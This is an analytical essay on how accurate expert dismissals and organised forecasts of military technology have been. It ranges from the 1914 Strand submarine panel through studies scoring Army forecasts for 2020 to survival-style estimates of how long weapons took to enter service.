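Several well-known remarks cannot be counted as expert dismissals. Tesla is the only source for the story that an official laughed at his boat. Colonel Becker (on liquid fuel) and Charles Wilson (on satellites) were funding the technologies they played down. Fermi gave a nuclear chain reaction a ten percent chance, which is not a denial, and Rutherford's "moonshine" speech was about atomic power, not weapons.

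### "Danger!" and its panel

Most dismissals are remembered because they proved wrong. The *Strand Magazine* collected a set before anyone knew the outcome. Its July 1914 issue carried "Danger!", a story by Arthur Conan Doyle in which Norland, a small European country, goes to war with Britain. Norland's eight submarines attack merchant ships of any nationality, and in about five weeks hunger forces Britain to make peace. The magazine printed comments from naval experts with the story, a month before Britain went to war.

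According to Johnson (2014), in *Conan Doyle on the Eve of World War One*, seven admirals replied, and the longest reply came from Fred T. Jane, who edited the standard reference book on warships. The Weekly Dispatch's *Stolen Blockade Plan* (1915) reprinted eight of the comments the following February. Five were by admirals and three were by others, so the *Strand* must have published at least ten comments, including those of all seven admirals.

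| Respondent | Reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Frank Bullen, writer of sea stories | "Eminently probable" | Attacks came, but Britain did not starve |
| Arnold White, naval writer | Food supply is the empire's weak point; the danger will come from a great power | Right |
| Admiral Sir Edward Seymour | Submarines might do this with very good fortune | Attacks came, with less effect |
| Admiral Sir William Kennedy | Too few boats to destroy all trade, but they might do a lot of damage | Right on both points |
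| Admiral Sir Compton Domvile | A submarine could not stay at sea alone that long without refuelling | Held in 1915, failed in 1916 |
| Fred T. Jane | Submarines are not yet capable of such damage | Held |
| Admiral W. H. Henderson | Far more submarines needed; no nation would permit attacks on neutral ships | Held on numbers, failed on conduct |
| Admiral C. C. Penrose Fitzgerald | No civilised nation would torpedo unarmed merchant ships | Failed |

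Of these eight, four doubted the story, three thought it could happen, and Kennedy was in between. In a passage introducing an online copy of Conan Doyle's *Great Britain and the Next War* (1913), the historian Peter Buitenhuis writes instead that seven experts replied and "all poured scorn on the story". Futility Closet's *Too Right* (2009) quotes only three sceptics. It includes Domvile's comparison of the story to Jules Verne but leaves out his point about fuel, the part that can be tested.

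Domvile, Jane and Henderson questioned what submarines could do. By July 1914 a submarine had sunk a ship in war only once, during the American Civil War. Henderson and Penrose Fitzgerald also questioned whether a navy would sink merchant ships without warning, since the accepted rules allowed a warship only to stop and search them first. *Danger! Conan Doyle and the Submarine* (Price, 1996) explains why submarines fitted those rules badly. A submarine had to surface to stop a ship, which exposed it to attack, and it had no spare sailors to take the ship into port and no room for prisoners. Naval officers therefore assumed that submarines would attack only warships.

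German officers seem to have thought much the same. Before the war, the German navy had made no preparations to use submarines against trade, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1926). Germany considered the idea only after Britain had mined the North Sea, according to a book review published by the Naval Historical Foundation (2012). Penrose Fitzgerald was therefore right about Germany's plans at the time, but wrong to assume that its navy would keep to them when it was losing the war it had planned for.

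On 4 February 1915 Germany declared the waters around the British Isles a war zone. From 18 February its submarines could sink merchant ships there without warning, and neutral ships entered at their own risk. On 7 May a submarine torpedoed the British liner *Lusitania*, killing 1,198 people by Price's count, 128 of them American. Outrage at the sinking led Germany to restrict the campaign, but it resumed unrestricted attacks in February 1917. That April, Price writes, submarines sank one in four ships entering the zone, and Britain had about six weeks' food left. Britain introduced convoys in May, and they reduced the losses.

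The claims about conduct failed within seven months, but most of the technical doubts held. In the story, Sirius's own boat sinks four large ships totalling 87,000 tons in under five weeks. German submarines sank 1,845,000 tons between February and April 1917, according to the BBC's *Arthur Conan Doyle's eerie vision of the future of war*. Germany had a little over 100 boats available, so each sank on average about 6,000 tons a month, less than a tenth of Sirius's total. Domvile's objection held for about two years, until the German submarine U-53 crossed to Rhode Island and back without refuelling in the autumn of 1916, a voyage of about six weeks.

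Conan Doyle doubted his own story's plot. In his 1913 article, he expected submarines to raise food prices but could not imagine them cutting off most supplies. When the German campaign began, he told the Weekly Dispatch that it would have no real effect on the war, though the danger would have been real if the war had come five years later. The New York Times repeated the five-year figure in its headline to *Doyle Doesn't Fear Submarine Raids*. The crisis came two years after the campaign began. German newspapers credited Conan Doyle with the blockade, which embarrassed him, but the credit was useful propaganda and so is poor evidence that the story influenced the navy.

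Age may not explain the mistakes of the admirals, whom Price describes as retired, because a younger officer was wrong too. In a letter to *The Times* in December 1913, Conan Doyle quoted a naval officer "of the younger school", who said that submarines made it impossible to send an army abroad without grave risk of disaster. Eight months later the British Army crossed to France without losing a ship.

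### Twenty dismissals

The table leaves out the *Strand* panel and adds one more remark by Jane, made a month before "Danger!" appeared. Admiral Sir Percy Scott had argued that submarines would make battleships obsolete. Press' *Opinions of Experts* (1914) reports Jane's reply that submarines were too slow and sat too low for their crews to see over the waves.

| Date | Who | Claim | Type | Verdict |
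|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1914 | Rutherford | Control over radioactive decay not promising at present | Not soon | Held |
| June 1914 | Jane | Submarines will not end the battleship | Not useful | Held, though his reason failed within months |
| 1916 | Wilkinson | Flying bomb too inaccurate | Not useful | Held |
| 1935 | Wilkins and Watson-Watt | No radio death ray | Impossible | Held so far |
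| 1936 | Woolley | Rocket flight into space impracticable | Impossible | Failed, 1957 |
| 1939 | Bohr | Atomic bomb would take a whole country's efforts | Too costly | Failed, 1945 |
| 1939 | Tizard and Lindemann | Atomic bomb impracticable | Impossible | Failed, 1945 |
| 1942–44 | Towers and Nimitz | TDR-1 drone unproven and not needed | Not useful | Held |
| 1943 | Cherwell | No rocket can reach London from France | Impossible | Failed, 1944 |
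| 1945 | Leahy | Atomic bomb will never go off | Impossible | Failed within months |
| December 1945 | Bush | No accurate 3,000-mile atomic rocket for many years | Not soon | Held |
| 1947 | Military scientists | Missiles beyond 3,000 miles 25 years off | Not soon | Failed after 12 years |
| 1947 | Chidlaw | No results from a 5,000-mile rocket for 8 to 10 years | Not soon | Held |
| 1949 | Bush | Multi-stage missile astronomically expensive | Too costly | Failed, 1959 |
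| 1956 | Woolley | Nobody will pay to reach the Moon | Too costly | Failed, 1969 |
| 1961 | Kennedy | Useful nuclear-powered aircraft very remote | Not useful | Held |
| 1984 | Ornstein and colleagues | Military AI unreliable in unforeseen situations | Not useful | Unsettled |
| 1987 | American Physical Society group | No substantial beam weapon in missile defence before 2000 | Not soon | Held |
| 2015 | British government | Autonomous weapons "do not and may never" exist | Impossible | Depends on the definition |
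| 2017 | Scharre | "Slaughterbots" scenario far-fetched | Not useful | Mixed |

Seventeen of these have a clear verdict. The panel adds five claims, counting Henderson's two separately and leaving out Kennedy's mild doubt. Penrose Fitzgerald's claim and Henderson's claim about conduct fall under "not useful or not used".

| Type of claim | Scored | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 5 | 4 |
| Not soon | 8 | 2 |
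| Not useful or not used | 6 | 2 |
| Too costly | 3 | 3 |

Claims of impossibility failed much more often (four of five) than claims about timing (two of eight), but the samples are tiny. The usual 95 percent interval for the underlying failure rate runs from 28 to 99 percent for impossibility claims and from 3 to 65 percent for timing claims. Even these intervals understate the uncertainty, because the formula assumes independent cases drawn at random, and one adviser, Frederick Lindemann (later Lord Cherwell), had a share in two of the four failed impossibility claims.

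Part of the gap between "not soon" and "impossible" comes from how they are scored. A prediction of "not soon" is confirmed if the technology hasn't appeared by the deadline. "Impossible" has no deadline, so it can be proved wrong in any year but never confirmed. Selective quotation widens the gap, because few people reprint a dismissal that proved correct.

The cost claims failed because Bohr, Bush and Woolley, who all understood that the project would be enormous, underestimated what a government would pay when it feared that a rival would get there first. The two claims about conduct failed similarly, because war changed what Germany was willing to do. The doubts about usefulness that proved right, such as Wilkinson's and Nimitz's, were about a particular machine that the speaker could compare with the alternatives.

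### Nerve and imagination

Arthur C. Clarke, in *Hazards of Prophecy* (1962), sorted failed predictions into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but does not see, or will not accept, what they imply. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts but makes no allowance for a vital fact that is still undiscovered.

Clarke's best example of a failure of nerve is a 1926 argument by Professor A. W. Bickerton. To escape the Earth, a projectile must reach seven miles per second, which takes 15,180 calories per gram. Nitroglycerine releases less than 1,500 calories per gram, so Bickerton concluded that it could not lift even itself. But only the payload has to escape. The fuel can burn close to the ground and pass its energy to a much smaller payload, so Bickerton's figures show only that each pound of payload needs at least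 ten pounds of explosive. In 1941 the astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a rocket would need to weigh a million tons at take-off for every pound it carried to the Moon and back. Clarke puts the true figure at very roughly one ton. Campbell's mathematics was sound, but he had chosen a wasteful route and an acceleration so low that the rocket burned most of its fuel holding itself up.

As an example of failed imagination, Clarke cites the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that nobody could ever learn the chemical composition of the stars. The spectroscope, which identifies elements by the light they give off, proved him wrong. Clarke also cites Rutherford, who made no allowance for a discovery such as fission.

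Bush's engineering judgement was better than Clarke allows. Clarke calls the American neglect of long-range rockets after 1945 the greatest failure of nerve in history. But by his own definition a failure of nerve requires having all the relevant facts, and Bush did not have the blunt nose cone or the light hydrogen bomb.

Clarke also criticises a speech that Cherwell gave in the House of Lords in May 1945. Cherwell calculated correctly that a very long-range rocket would be more than 90 percent fuel, and he let his listeners conclude that its tiny payload made it useless. An atomic warhead would change that conclusion. Because Cherwell knew about the bomb but could not mention it, his speech is poor evidence of what he believed.

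Four of the 11 failed claims fit Clarke's "failure of nerve" reasonably well: Woolley's in 1936, Tizard and Lindemann's, Cherwell's in 1943 and Leahy's. None of the 11 is clearly a failure of imagination. The other seven concern cost, conduct, a date and a submarine's endurance, and they fit poorly because Clarke's scheme deals with what is physically possible. The scheme also gives little help in advance, because nobody can be sure that all the vital facts are known until the weapon works or the effort ends. But Campbell and Cherwell each relied on a wrong assumption that a specialist could have corrected at the time, and a forecaster can look for such assumptions before the outcome is known.

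Clarke's First Law holds that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible "is very probably wrong". Four in five dismissals failed, which seems to support the law, but Clarke collected his cases from the failures. His other rule, that people will achieve anything theoretically possible if they want it enough, cannot be refuted, because anyone can explain a weapon that was never built by saying that nobody wanted it enough.

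Clarke's own forecasts were mixed. In 1946 he won a prize for an essay on rockets and war, which the history blog Airminded has compared with what happened. Airminded's *Arthur C. Clarke and the future of warfare — II* notes that he foresaw missiles fired from submarines and aircraft flown by controllers watching television screens. But *Arthur C. Clarke and the future of warfare — I* reports that he expected rockets to make aircraft carriers obsolete and thought they might do the same to tanks. He also more or less dismissed chemical rockets in space for anything except scientific exploration. A chemical rocket put CORONA, the first successful spy satellite, into orbit 14 years later. That would count as a failed dismissal, but the blog is paraphrasing Clarke, so by the first step above it stays off the list until someone checks his essay.

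### Two shares that are easy to confuse

People who argue from experts' past dismissals usually start with weapons that exist and ask how many of them experts once rejected. A forecaster facing a new proposal that experts reject needs to know instead what share of rejected proposals were later built.

Suppose inventors propose 1,000 weapons. Experts dismiss 900 and take the other 100 seriously.

| | Arrived | Never arrived | Total |
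|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Taken seriously | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Experts dismissed 900 of the weapons, and 45 of those, or 5 percent, arrived. A weapon they took seriously was three times as likely to arrive. But the 45 make up 75 percent of the 60 weapons that did arrive, so a book about only the successes would make the experts look hopeless.

The effect of a dismissal on a forecast depends on how often experts also dismiss weapons that never arrive:

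odds after the dismissal = odds before × (share of arrivals dismissed ÷ share of non-arrivals dismissed)

Here the odds of arrival before considering the experts' opinions are 60 to 940, or about 0.064. Experts dismissed 75 percent of the arrivals and 91 percent of the non-arrivals, so a dismissal lowers the odds to about 0.053, and the probability from 6 percent to 5. Routine scepticism therefore barely changes the forecast. Their approval is stronger evidence because they give it rarely, and it raises the probability from 6 percent to 15.

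Korzekwa (2022) reports in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* that relevant experts usually disagreed about what would work until it did. Few of the researchers racing to build the first laser expected the winning design to succeed, and some Manhattan Project scientists expected the bomb to fail. Korzekwa cautions that he did not check the pattern rigorously and that his sample has obvious biases. He studied advances that happened, so he can show that doubt often comes before success but not how often it comes before failure.

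Experts dismissed fewer of the weapons that were later fielded than popular accounts suggest. Of eleven kinds of weapon with reasonably firm dates of service, only five have a prominent expert dismissal on record: the atomic bomb, the V-2, the intercontinental missile, the drone and the armed ground sentry. The other six are guided bombs, the V-1, the reconnaissance satellite, the homing torpedo, the ship defence gun and the short-range laser. Doubts about these six may have gone unrecorded, so five in eleven is a minimum.

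Nobody can work out the second share, the fraction of dismissed ideas that later entered service, from famous quotations, because those are chosen from dismissals of weapons that did arrive. That requires a list of rejected ideas drawn up before anyone knew which would succeed. The best candidate is the list of 26 suggestions that RAND's weapons panel discarded in 1964. If two of them had since entered service, the share would be 8 percent, and if ten had, it would be 38 percent. A forecaster would give a new dismissal much more weight in the first case than in the second.

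## How accurate organised military forecasts have been

A few researchers have avoided the selection bias in famous quotations by collecting whole sets of forecasts and scoring every one. For technology forecasts that look more than ten years ahead, the accuracy they report ranges from 14 to 76 percent. Some of that spread comes from differences in the forecasts, but much comes from differences in the scoring rules.

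### Eighty-one statements about 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018) reported the highest accuracy, in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. Alexander Kott was then chief scientist of the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, and Philip Perconti was its director. They searched for works from 1990 to 2000 that described warfare in 2020 and kept five: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, the findings of an Army group called Army After Next, and Ralph Peters's novel *The War in 2020*. From these they took 81 statements about ground warfare, such as "A tank munition will be laser-guided".

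A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a system that had passed its qualifying tests (technology readiness level 8), was on sale, or was in operational use, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti did not require level 9, because reaching it takes a real military mission, and whether one happens depends on politics.

Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements in their own fields on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). They gave 637 grades, at least four for each statement. Where they disagreed, Kott and Perconti took the prevailing view and gave extra weight to whoever knew the field best. The average was 0.76.

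| Category | Type | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | Information | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | Information | 0.94 |
| Command and control | Information | 0.81 |
| Weapons against targets out of sight | Physical | 0.75 |
| Protection | Physical | 0.67 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | Physical | 0.66 |
| Weapons against targets in direct view | Physical | 0.50 |

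The 38 statements about information technologies averaged 0.87, and the 43 about physical ones averaged 0.65. If both kinds were equally easy to forecast, the probability of a gap that large appearing by chance would be less than 1 in 200. Counting half-true statements as failures raises that probability to about 1 in 30.

Kott and Perconti also used more generous measures, by which 81 percent of the statements were at least half true and 89 percent pointed to a line of research that had advanced and was still active. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), they restated the result for the NATO Defense College as "76% or better", depending on the definition, and recommended such forecasts to NATO's research managers.

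### What the 76 percent leaves out

The figure reflects what engineers could build more than what soldiers had. The TDR-1 drone of 1944 would pass the test easily, although it saw only a month of combat. A forecast about American forces also passes if only China has the weapon.

Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats. If a source said that X might be available by 2020 given enough progress in some field, they rewrote it as "X will be available by 2020". They also had to ignore O'Hanlon's long discussion of his uncertainties. Removing the caveats held the forecasters to a stricter standard, so it probably did not inflate the average. But without the caveats, we can't check whether the things a forecaster called 60 percent likely happened about 60 percent of the time.

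They also dropped statements too vague to grade, such as "growing role of information". That was unavoidable, but it meant that a forecaster who wrote ten vague sentences and one precise, correct one could score 100 percent.

Some of the remaining statements were easy to get right because the technology already existed. In 1996, one source forecast a stealthy cruise missile, six years after the U.S. Air Force received its first. Peters's 1991 novel used drones as scouts, which the Lightning Bug drone had been doing since 1964. A fair test would compare the forecasters with someone who listed what armies already had or were developing, but Kott and Perconti did not make this comparison.

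They acknowledge a bigger gap, which is that they did not count technologies that none of their sources had predicted. An earlier Army review, *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21* (Lyons, Chait and Willcox, 2008), did count them. For the review, the Army's most senior scientists assessed the National Academies' *STAR 21* (1992), which forecast which technologies would be ready within 10 to 15 years, in time for the Army to build them into its systems by 2020. The forecasts' overall grade was a C. Of 104 topics, about a quarter were about right, a quarter had progressed more slowly than forecast, a quarter were wrong, and the forecasters had missed just under a quarter altogether. Only a handful had moved faster than forecast.

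The missed topics included the World Wide Web, the spread of hand-held GPS receivers, very small drones, bomb-disposal robots and the fibre laser, which later made short-range laser weapons practical. The overestimates included the electromagnetic gun. The Army scientists of 2008 thought artillery versions might enter service by 2025 if a demonstration succeeded, and that forecast also failed.

Excluding the topics it missed, STAR 21 got about a third of its forecasts right. Giving half marks to forecasts that were too fast or too slow raises its score to about 50 percent. If Kott and Perconti's sources had missed technologies at the STAR 21 rate, and each miss scored zero, their average score of 0.76 would fall to about 0.58. Nobody knows their real miss rate, and any list of misses depends on what the graders remember.

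All ten of Kott and Perconti's graders worked for the Army, which has an interest in believing that its forecasts are useful. But the scientists who gave STAR 21 a C also worked for the Army, so Army graders are not always generous. The 89 percent figure deserves more suspicion because Kott and Perconti worked it out themselves, by asking whether research was still active, and they led one of the Army's research laboratories.

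### Forecasts that a weapon would not arrive

At least five of the 81 statements predicted that something would not be available or would not change, and all five came from O'Hanlon's book. Kott and Perconti published no individual grades for them, so the verdicts below are based on other evidence.

| O'Hanlon's forecast for 2020 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| No electromagnetic guns on ground or air platforms | Held |
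| Tanks no lighter than in the 1990s | Held for the main Western tanks |
| No laser weapons on ground or air platforms | Failed under the study's rule |
| No battery-driven battlefield vehicles | Held for crewed combat vehicles, failed for small robots |
| Networks unable to distribute images on the battlefield | Failed; American troops were receiving live drone video in the 2000s |

Whether the laser forecast was right depends on the rule used to judge it. O'Hanlon wrote in his later review, *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, that small lasers had reached ground vehicles but that wide deployment was still in the future. The forecast failed under Kott and Perconti's rule, which required only experimental use, but it held by the standard of regular service in an army.

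Other forecasts on the same list contradicted two of these. Peters forecast an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, and both Peters and the magazine article forecast airborne lasers destroying enemy aircraft. At most one statement in each pair could be right. These four were among only nine in the lowest-scoring category, which helps explain its average of 0.50. Without them, physical technologies would still score below 0.7, so they don't explain the gap with information technologies.

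An army cannot use a high average accuracy to decide which of two opposing forecasts to believe. Army After Next forecast light combat vehicles that an aircraft-like frame could carry at up to 200 kilometres per hour. O'Hanlon saw nothing in the trends for engines or armour that would let light, fast vehicles replace heavy tanks. The Army relied on lighter vehicles in its Future Combat Systems programme, which it later cancelled. Kott (2019) argues in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* that the Army should have predicted in the 1990s that the technology was decades away. O'Hanlon had published much of that warning by 2000.

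### How the scoring rule sets the score

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found a far lower success rate in a mixed set of technology forecasts. According to Kott and Perconti, 38 to 39 percent of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14 percent of those looking eleven years or more ahead.

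They counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's time span on either side of the predicted year. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a follow-up by the same team, gives an example. An event predicted in 1990 for the year 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003.

Under that rule, a forecast can fail because the technology arrives too early. In 1953 the U.S. Air Force planned to have an intercontinental missile in operation by 1965. That was 12 years ahead, so the missile had to arrive between 1961 and 1968 for the forecast to count as correct. The Atlas missile went on alert in 1959, so the forecast fails. Kott and Perconti would have marked it entirely true, because the missile existed by 1965.

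Richard Albright's 2002 study, *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, assessed Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations by a third method. Eight judges rated each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" through "Okay", "Not Yet" and "Oops" to "What?". The study counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better.

| | Kott and Perconti | Lyons and colleagues | Fye and colleagues | Albright |
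|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives well before the forecast date | Success | Underestimate | Failure | Success |
| Arrives somewhat late | Failure or part marks | Overestimate | Success | Failure |
| Arrives, but nobody forecast it | Ignored | Miss | Ignored | Ignored |
| Result | 76% | About 25% | 14% beyond eleven years | About 45% |

The studies scored different forecasts as well as using different rules. Fye and colleagues excluded forecasts that looked more than 20 years ahead, while nearly all of Kott and Perconti's looked at least that far. Nobody has scored one set of forecasts under all four rules, so it is unknown how much of the gap comes from scoring. Kott and Perconti's figure is the closest guide to how accurately forecasters predict whether a weapon will exist by a certain year. Their accuracy in predicting the year it arrives is probably nearer to Fye's figure.

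Broad wording can also raise a forecast's score. Muehlhauser lists the four forecasts that Albright's judges rated highest. One predicted many uses for lasers, including measuring, cutting, welding and destroying things in defence. By 2000 lasers were used for most of these purposes, but no armed force had a laser weapon that could shoot down missiles. The judges gave one of their four lowest ratings to a separate forecast of cheap and reasonably effective ground-based missile defence.

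Mullins's team checked 423 forecasts that looked ten years or more ahead, covering economics and population as well as technology. Those based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion, and looking further ahead made no clear difference. Like Fye and colleagues, the team found that forecasters expected events too late as often as too early. This comparison leaves out technologies that never arrived, because they have no arrival date from which to measure the error. Optimistic forecasts were most wrong in those cases, so the finding doesn't show that forecasters are free of the optimism common among weapons developers.

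### O'Hanlon marks his own work

In his 2000 book, O'Hanlon rated how far 29 military technologies would advance by 2020. "Moderate" meant improvements of up to a couple of tens of percent, "high" meant roughly 50 to 100 percent, and "revolutionary" meant that forces could do important things they had been unable even to attempt. He based his ratings on physical limits, the engineering literature and consultations with the weapons laboratories. In 2018 he reviewed his forecasts and gave himself an A-minus.

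| Rating in 2000 | Number | Unchanged in 2018 | Revised in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary | 2 (computer hardware and software) | 2 | None |
| High | 8 | 0 | Robotics up to revolutionary; seven down to moderate |
| Moderate | 19 | 17 | Missiles and radar up to high |

Judged by his own revisions, 19 of O'Hanlon's 29 ratings were right, or 66 percent. He revised all eight of his "high" ratings. A forecaster who had rated everything "moderate" would have been right 24 times, or 83 percent, but would have missed computers and drones. O'Hanlon got computers right, which mattered more than several correct guesses about fuels and explosives. He also rated lasers and electric guns "moderate" and left both ratings unchanged.

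He names two failures of foresight, in robotics and cybersecurity. He had underrated robotics because he studied technologies one at a time and did not see what small, cheap computers would do when combined with aircraft and sensors. The wars that followed the September 2001 attacks also gave the American military an urgent reason to arm drones. In cybersecurity, he had expected much better computers but had not expected armed forces to build them carelessly into almost every weapon, where an enemy could attack them. He thinks this may be the most consequential development of the period.

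He gave these marks before the full-scale war in Ukraine. In 2018 he still described drones and other robots as important only in niche areas of military operations. That is no longer true, since Ukraine makes millions of drones a year.

O'Hanlon's review and Kott and Perconti's study also overlap. O'Hanlon's book supplied 33 of the forecasts in the study, more than any other source, so the two results should not count as independent evidence that military forecasts are accurate.

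### Why information technologies scored better

Several studies found that forecasts about information technologies were more accurate than others. Albright's judges rated about 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication as correct, and fewer than half of those in every other field. Fye and colleagues also found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than the rest, though they could not explain why from their data.

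Albright's explanation is that computing and communication were already visibly getting better and cheaper in 1967, at a steady pace, so forecasters only had to extend the trends. O'Hanlon's figures fit this. A chip held several thousand transistors around 1970, about 10 million in 2000 and more than a billion by 2015, but large warships still travel at about 30 knots, as they did a century ago.

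Some physical technologies have trends too. Kott measured the energy that guns, bows and tanks can direct at a target each second, per unit of the system's weight. He estimates that it has doubled about every 15 years since the 1830s, a rate that would triple it in about 24 years. But he fitted this trend to weapons that already existed, and he acknowledges a good deal of scatter around it.

Rapid progress also makes it easy to predict correctly whether something will exist. If computers improve a hundredfold in 15 years, almost any reasonable device that depends on them will appear within 20. But the same progress produces things nobody thought to forecast. Most of STAR 21's serious misses were in computing and communications, and both of O'Hanlon's failures came from cheap computing. Forecasts about information technologies were therefore the most accurate, but forecasters probably also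 overlooked more developments in that field than in any other.

### Experts and everyone else

George Wise's study of American predictions from 1890 to 1940 covers an earlier period and a wider range of people. He found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that expertise in the specific field was unrelated to it. Predictions about a technology's effects on society were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

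He also compared the accuracy of people who predicted change with that of people who predicted no change, and found no significant difference. In these studies, the predictions of no change come closest to a sample of expert dismissals that was not chosen for being wrong. The comparison suggests that sceptics of that period were about as reliable as enthusiasts, and that neither group was very reliable.

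Specialists still had something to offer despite Wise's result, because they can often tell whether a particular number is wrong, as Isaac Lubbock could have done for Lord Cherwell's rocket. But forecasting when a technology will arrive also requires judgements about money, rivals and wars, where they have no special knowledge.

### How the U.S. Army forecasts now

The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026) examines the Army's current forecasting methods. Focused Excursions, a series of quarterly events, brings scientists and soldiers together to consider what could be possible by 2040. The Futures Studies Program, under a separate command, develops the Army's ideas about how it will fight in that year. It usually works at the secret level, and most Army scientists cannot easily get its reports. The Mad Scientist Initiative works in public and draws in outsiders, but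 it has few staff and no route for turning its ideas into equipment.

The report found "no substantive evidence of integration" between these efforts and the Army's research. Almost none of the Army's tools for thinking about the future gave results precise enough for research planners to use. Many officers seemed to regard wargaming as the most important forecasting tool. But according to the report, a wargame only explores how forces might respond to a scenario that someone has already forecast, and the Army mostly uses wargames for near-term technology.

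Kott told the committee that surprise usually comes from when and how someone deploys a technology, and seldom from the technology itself. Ukraine's small attack drones, built largely from consumer parts, are an example. His own study with Perconti deliberately left out deployment, so its 76 percent accuracy figure covers only the technology itself, which he thinks is the less common source of surprise.

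The committee recommends science fiction as a source of ideas, but admits that its examples of successful predictions benefit from hindsight. It also gives one example of a failure, a powered combat suit with functions borrowed from the film *Iron Man*, which the Army began in 2012 and cancelled in 2019 because it was not technically feasible.

None of the four recommendations in the report's chapter on forecasting asks the Army to write down dated forecasts and score them later, a practice Kott and Perconti had urged in 2018. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) had played down the need for such scoring, arguing that a forecast can succeed without being accurate. That is reasonable for a forecast meant to prompt preparation, but a planner choosing between two forecasts needs to know which forecaster has been right more often.

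## Turning the lags into a probability

A planner who cannot find a forecaster with a good record can instead calculate how often past weapons arrived within a given number of years. The result is most useful as a yearly probability, the chance that a technology arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. A median lag is little help with a project that has already run for thirty years, but a yearly probability still applies.

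### Weapons that are still waiting

Armed forces have funded railguns since about 1980 and, as far as anyone knows, have yet to field one, so the lag from first funding is at least 46 years. Statisticians call this a censored case. Leaving it out makes lags look too short, and so does entering it as 46 years, because that treats the gun as if it had been fielded this year.

Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard remedy in 1958, for medical studies that end while some patients are still alive. The analyst lines up all the cases by years since the start date. Whenever one or more of them arrive, the analyst multiplies the share still waiting by

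1 − (arrivals ÷ cases still waiting just before)

A censored case counts among those waiting until its last known year. Then it drops out, and the share stays as it was.

The record cards in earlier sections give both start dates for fifteen weapons. A plus sign marks a censored case.

| Weapon | Fielded | Years from first serious proposal | Years from first funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing torpedo | 1943 | 8 | 1½ |
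| Guided bombs | 1943 | 28 | 4 |
| V-1 | 1944 | 26 | 9 |
| V-2 | 1944 | 21 | 13 |
| Atomic bomb | 1945 | 5 | 6 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 14 | 13 |
| Reconnaissance satellite | 1960 | 15 | 4 |
| Drone | 1964 | 49 | 47 |
| Ship defence gun | 1980 | 10 | 10 |
| Armed ground sentry | 2010 | 25 | 7 |
| Drone that picks targets by sight | 2025, probable | 42 | 42 |
| Short-range laser | 2025 | 65 | 63 |
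| Beam defence against long-range missiles | No | 48+ | 43+ |
| Railgun | No | 106+ | 46+ |
| Nuclear-powered bomber | No | 80+ | 80+ |

Several entries depend on a choice of dates. The torpedo's proposal can be dated only to the 1930s, so its entry uses 1935, the middle of the decade. The laser's funding date is 1962. The drone's entry runs from Hewitt and Sperry's flying bomb of 1915 to the Lightning Bug. The United States granted a little money for the atomic bomb in 1939, the year before Frisch and Peierls did their calculation, so its funding came before its first serious proposal. The death ray is missing because nobody produced a workable scheme or paid for a programme.

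Counting from first funding, the calculation runs as follows.

| Years since first funding | Arrivals | Waiting just before | Share still waiting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1½ | 1 | 15 | 93% |
| 4 | 2 | 14 | 80% |
| 6 | 1 | 12 | 73% |
| 7 | 1 | 11 | 67% |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 60% |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 53% |
| 13 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| 42 | 1 | 6 | 33% |
| 47 | 1 | 3 | 22% |
| 63 | 1 | 2 | 11% |

Beam defence and the railgun drop out between the arrivals at 42 and 47 years, leaving three weapons waiting instead of five. The drone's arrival at 47 years therefore cuts the remaining share by a third. The last rows are not very reliable because each rests on two or three weapons.

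The same method gives four sets of results, depending on the start date and on whether the three failures are in the sample.

| | From proposal, all 15 | From proposal, 12 arrivals only | From funding, all 15 | From funding, 12 arrivals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median lag in years | 26 | 23 | 13 | 9½ |
| Arrived within 10 years | 20% | 25% | 47% | 58% |
| Arrived within 25 years | 47% | 58% | 60% | 75% |
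| Arrived within 50 years | 75% | 92% | 78% | 92% |
| Average yearly probability | 2.2% | 3.9% | 3.1% | 5.5% |

The last row shows the number of arrivals divided by the total years the weapons spent waiting. Counting from first funding, for example, the fifteen weapons waited a total of about 389 years and 12 arrived, a rate of 3.1 percent a year.

For a ten-year forecast, the choice of start date matters more than whether the failures are counted. Starting from funding instead of a proposal more than doubles the chance of arrival, while dropping the failures raises it by a quarter. Over fifty years, the start date hardly matters. Dropping the failures has a larger effect on the average yearly probability, which almost doubles, because three of them account for 43 percent of the total waiting time, whichever start date is used.

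The sample of fifteen weapons almost certainly includes too few failures, with only three. RAND's weapons panel drew up its list in 1964, before anyone knew the outcomes, and 8 of the 23 scorable weapons on it that did not yet exist have arrived in the 62 years since. A constant yearly probability of 0.7 percent would produce that result, and this is about a third of the lowest figure in the table. The panel's list included ideas that nobody had funded, so it suits forecasts about proposals better than forecasts about funded programmes.

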